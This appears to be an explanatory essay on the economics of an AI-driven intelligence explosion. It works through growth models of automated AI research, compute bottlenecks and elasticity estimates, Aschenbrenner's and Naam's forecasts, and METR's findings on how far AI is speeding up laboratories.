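An AI organization compounds through the same feedback loops as other kinds of AI labor. If it sells something, it compounds through revenue, like a fleet of remote workers, and if it does AI research, it compounds through software improvements. Replacing human managers changes how fast those loops can run.

Management matters because research tasks depend on one another. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as a set of tasks divided between AI and people, where doing much more of one task cannot fully make up for doing too little of another. A company whose agents write code a thousand times faster will still wait for the committee that approves projects, unless agents take over the committee's work too.

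The copies then have to coordinate with each other. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* cites Tom Davidson, now at Forethought, who thinks fewer than a hundred top researchers drive the biggest innovations in AI today. He compares running millions of copies to going from one family doing all the research to a city the size of New York doing it. A city that size would not finish a project a hundred thousand times faster than a family.

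Naam's *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* reviews experiments in which many agents work in parallel. He finds that adding agents helps a great deal with getting through many problems quickly, but much less with harder problems, where the gains shrink fast and may stop altogether. He concludes that models of runaway growth assume far larger gains from parallel agents than the experiments show, though he says there is less data than he would like.

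Patel's automated firms would compound by copying themselves and keeping the procedures that work best. Each round of improvement would have to wait for evidence about which procedures work. If a new pricing policy takes six months to show up in sales, a firm with a thousand copies can test a thousand policies in that time, but it must still wait six months to build on the best one.

### Researchers: a loop through software

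An automated researcher can improve AI by writing better software, which lets the same chips run more researchers or better ones. This requires neither a customer nor a factory. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines the hypothesis that this would cause a runaway feedback loop once AI could handle the whole development cycle, from posing research questions to testing new systems.

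The standard model comes from the economics of innovation:

growth rate of A = θ × L^λ × A^(−β)

A is the level of software. It doubles when developers need half as much computing power to train a model of the same ability. Cunningham and colleagues note that the computing power needed to match GPT-2, a model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 in seven years. L is the amount of research labor, and θ is a constant that sets the units. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra labor helps, and is usually below 1 because researchers duplicate each other's work and have to coordinate. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find as software improves.

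With human researchers, A can grow steadily only if L keeps growing. A laboratory that stops hiring slows down as the easy ideas run out. With automated researchers on a fixed set of chips, L rises by itself, because software that is twice as efficient lets the company run twice as many of them. L then rises in step with A, and the model becomes

growth rate of A ∝ A^(λ − β)

Growth accelerates if λ is greater than β, stays constant if they are equal and slows down if λ is smaller.

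For example, let β be 0.5 and λ be 0.75, and let the first doubling of A take 12 months. Each later doubling takes about 16% less time than the one before, so the second takes ten months and the third eight and a half. Infinitely many doublings would take a little over six years in total. No real system could follow the formula that far, since software has physical limits and a training run takes time. If λ were 0.25 instead, the second doubling would take just over 14 months and the third 17, and growth would keep slowing.

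The ratio λ/β is the "returns to R&D". *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* defines it as the number of times software efficiency doubles when research input doubles, so returns are 2 if efficiency quadruples. Returns above 1 make the loop accelerate.

Aschenbrenner estimates the returns to research effort in *Situational Awareness* with what he calls napkin math. Algorithms improved about a hundredfold in four years, while research effort at a leading laboratory grew perhaps tenfold. On these numbers, the returns are about 2. Cunningham and colleagues get only about 1 because they assume research effort grew much faster. They roughly estimate that software efficiency, research staff and experiment compute have each tripled every year, or grown about 81-fold in four years.

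Aschenbrenner's estimate also leaves out the growth in experiment compute. Suppose headcount grew tenfold in four years, as he thinks, and experiment compute grew 3.3-fold a year, or about 119-fold in total. If both contribute equally, their combined input grew about 34-fold, and the returns are 1.3. Automation without new chips increases only labor, which is half of the input, so the relevant returns are half of 1.3, or 0.65. At that level, the loop slows down instead of producing an explosion. Some of the progress Aschenbrenner attributes to researchers may have come from their growing supply of chips.

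Forethought writes in its paper on the three types that the software loop would more likely than not accelerate, and that loops through chips could follow.

### When labor has to wait for experiments

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, add experiment compute to the model. They replace L with effective research effort F, which combines labor with experiment compute E:

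F = [γE^s + (1 − γ)L^s]^(1/s), where s = (σ − 1)/σ

The weight γ (gamma) reflects how much experiment compute contributes. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily a laboratory can make up for a shortage of one input with more of the other. When σ is 1, the formula becomes F = E^γ × L^(1−γ).

The table shows how research effort changes when a laboratory adds labor but no chips, assuming γ is one half. The last column gives Whitfill and Wu's conditions for explosive growth, rewritten in terms of β.

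| σ | Effort with 4 times the labor | Effort with a million times the labor | Growth runs away if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 times | 2 times | β is below zero |
| 1 | 2 times | 1,000 times | (1 − γ)λ is greater than β |
| 2 | 2.25 times | About 250,000 times | λ is greater than β |

The three cases are hard to tell apart when labor increases fourfold, but when it increases a millionfold, a laboratory's effort doubles in one case and grows by a factor of a quarter of a million in another. Experience with today's AI assistants is therefore a poor guide to what a huge automated workforce would achieve. When σ is below 1, the loop can run away only if ideas get easier to find as software improves, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

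One estimate of σ, the elasticity of substitution between computing and labor, uses spending by OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages over that period. If firms responded by buying much more computing per employee, the two inputs are substitutes. This method gives a σ of 2.58, which would allow an intelligence explosion.

But the models also got bigger, so an experiment close to the size of the best model needed more computing power every year. Whitfill and Wu therefore repeated the estimate using the number of such experiments a firm could run instead of its raw computing power. This time σ was −0.10. The economic model doesn't allow negative values, but the result is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the number of experiments rises too.

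Both estimates use the same 27 observations, one for each firm and year, and Whitfill and Wu do not claim to know which is right. The data on experiments is especially rough. They assumed that every firm in every year used a third as much computing for research as for training, based on one report about OpenAI. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs 10%. An error in the assumed ratio does not matter if the true ratio was constant, but if it changed a lot over the decade, neither estimate of σ is reliable.

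Aschenbrenner agrees that experiment compute is probably the most important bottleneck, but he thinks automated researchers could use it at least ten times more effectively. They could test ideas at small scale. The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, was first trained on eight chips. They could also check every line of code before starting an experiment. Colleagues at AI laboratories told him that avoiding silly bugs and running only informative experiments would cut the compute needed for most projects by a factor of three to ten. Automated researchers could also learn to predict results. An intern at one laboratory described to him repeatedly suggesting experiments whose results his supervisor said she already knew.

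Small experiments are less useful if ideas behave differently in large models. Cunningham and colleagues cite research finding that pretraining algorithms improved about 2.5-fold a year at the scale of the best models, but only 1.5-fold at small scale. Some of the most valuable ideas would then show little benefit in small experiments.

Aschenbrenner also argues that each tenfold gain in training efficiency lets a company run ten times as many experiments, which is true if the models being tested stay at a fixed ability level. But the company will use the same gain to build a better flagship model, and Whitfill and Wu point out that the number of experiments it can run near that model's level then stays the same. How much the gain speeds up research therefore depends largely on whether the next breakthrough requires testing at the frontier.

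James Bradbury, a friend of Aschenbrenner's, objects that tens of thousands of academics study machine learning, yet perhaps a thousand people inside the laboratories produce most of the progress on the best models. He thinks the academics are held back only by a lack of computing power. Aschenbrenner replies that most academics were working on other subjects, and that those who did study language models lacked the laboratories' accumulated knowledge. He adds that Google DeepMind was rumored to have far more experiment compute than OpenAI without being far ahead. Neither example is strong evidence, because the academics lacked both computing power and inside knowledge, and the other example is a rumor about one rival.

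### A million times the effort for ten times the pace

Despite the bottlenecks, Aschenbrenner expects about a million times more research effort to make algorithms improve about ten times as fast, and he calls this conservative. If pace rises as a fixed power of effort, the exponent is 1/6, because

(1,000,000)^(1/6) = 10

This is a very low return. Doubling the pace takes 64 times the effort. OpenAI's researchers were running 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in August 2026. Even if each one had equaled a day of human work, which running time alone does not show, total effort would have been 4.1 times the human effort, and the pace would have been

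(1 + 3.1)^(1/6) ≈ 1.27

times what people could manage alone. So a company can have three busy agents for every researcher and be only about a quarter faster, without contradicting Aschenbrenner's forecast.

The exponent is an average over a very wide range, and the first additions to a research staff probably help more than the last. In Aschenbrenner's schedule, AI speeds up work by 1.5 to 2 times in 2026 or 2027, progress more than triples a year later, and the tenfold pace arrives in 2028 or 2029. METR found that Anthropic's benchmark scores have been rising at 1.9 times the earlier rate, which fits the first stage. With an exponent of 1/6, a 1.9-fold increase in pace would require 47 times the effort.

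According to The Indian Express, Anthropic employees who use its most capable internal model told METR that it makes them about 12 times as productive on average. If that estimate is taken literally, 12 times the effort gives about 1.5 times the pace at this exponent. The real gain is probably smaller, in which case each unit of effort raised the pace more than the exponent implies.

Amodei also estimates a speedup of about tenfold, but for discoveries in biology. He counts AI labor in geniuses, and the limits he considers include slow experiments on living things. Forethought's century of progress in a decade is also tenfold. This agreement is weak evidence that ten is right, because Amodei and Aschenbrenner both chose a round number that seemed modest next to the size of the AI workforce.

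Forethought's growth figure can be combined with Aschenbrenner's exponent. If AI research effort starts level with human effort and grows 25-fold a year, it reaches a million times the human level in just over four years. In a science with the same exponent, research would therefore reach the tenfold pace about four years after AI effort matched human effort. A science that depends more on experiments would take longer.

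Aschenbrenner also argues that the jump from hundreds of researchers to a hundred million is so large that it would produce a huge burst of progress even if the loop could not sustain itself. The model partly supports this. With λ at 1/6 and β at 1/3, the returns are only one half. The pace of progress starts at ten times normal and falls as ideas run out, but it stays above normal until software is a million times more efficient. At Aschenbrenner's trend rate, algorithms improve about 100,000-fold in a decade. In this example, the same improvement would take about three years, compared with one year if the pace stayed at ten times normal.

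### Whether the present loop sustains itself

AI can speed up research without making the acceleration self-sustaining. Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration self-sustaining if it continues with no growth in human labor, chips or other outside inputs, and they estimate how close AI companies are to reaching one.

They take the returns to research to be about 1, so the loop sustains itself if doubling software efficiency at least doubles research effort. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index, so each point must raise research effort by at least about 15% for the loop to sustain itself.

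Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released with Claude Code in February 2025. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain with Mythos Preview. Cunningham and colleagues consider that an overestimate, but even a fourfold gain over 16 points would be only about 9% per point. They conclude that the loop was too weak to sustain itself over this period, though it seems to be getting stronger.

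Newer self-reports could change the result. Anthropic's staff described a twelvefold gain to METR, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Taken literally, these figures put the latest step over the threshold if the newer model scores less than about 4.5 points above Mythos 5. However, the figures come from informal Slack polls and interviews.

Naam is more pessimistic in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, calculating that the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. In Cunningham and colleagues' formula, that shortfall would mean AI had made research only about 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive over those 16 points, instead of four times. The difference between the two estimates may therefore depend mainly on how far one trusts engineers' self-reports.

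Naam's main evidence is that over the first seven months of 2026, OpenAI's agents working alone reached an 80% success rate only on research tasks that take a person about 15 minutes. Fully automatic self-improvement would have to link many tasks that each take weeks. This is a strong argument against runaway self-improvement without people, but AI can also speed up research while people correct it, and METR found that most of the speed-up at Anthropic came from AI assisting people in this way.

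Naam also saw no sign in September that AI progress was speeding up, according to *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, a summary of the debate on the economics blog Noahpinion. METR published its assessment of Anthropic two months later. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI and found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. But METR's estimate of the acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how it analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when it includes other companies' models. Naam's claim looks too strong for Anthropic but may be nearly right for the industry.

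Noahpinion also describes work by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who find that each step in AI progress has cost more than the last and that ideas are probably getting harder to find. That alone does not rule out an explosion, because the model's β already accounts for this difficulty, and growth still accelerates if extra labor helps enough.

Patel takes the other side in the same summary. AI models went quickly from failing at arithmetic to solving famous problems, and he thinks AI research resembles mathematics because a model can practice on problems with checkable answers. An automated researcher working at ten times human speed, day and night, would do about 50 times as much each week as a person. But mathematics needs experiments less than any other science. At an exponent of 1/6, 50 times the work makes research only about 1.9 times as fast, so Patel's radical acceleration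 requires either far more researchers than there are now or a much better return on their work.

### Growth spurts

Even a loop that accelerates may do so only for a while. AI is better at improving some parts of a model than others, and Cunningham and colleagues show how the parts it improves less can become the bottleneck. If training consists of two processes that each use half the computing power, and automated researchers reduce one of them to almost nothing, the total falls by almost half and then stops falling. Some improvements also have a low ceiling. If a program already uses a chip at 50% of its capacity, its speed can at most double.

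The loop needs only the abilities that help with AI research, such as optimizing code and running well-defined experiments, which are easy to check. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think these narrow abilities are more likely to accelerate in the near term than the broad abilities that most of the economy pays for. Automated researchers could double training efficiency several times in a year and still produce a model that cannot recognize when a client is unhappy. They might also discover a method that lets models learn on the job, and then AI remote workers would improve very quickly.
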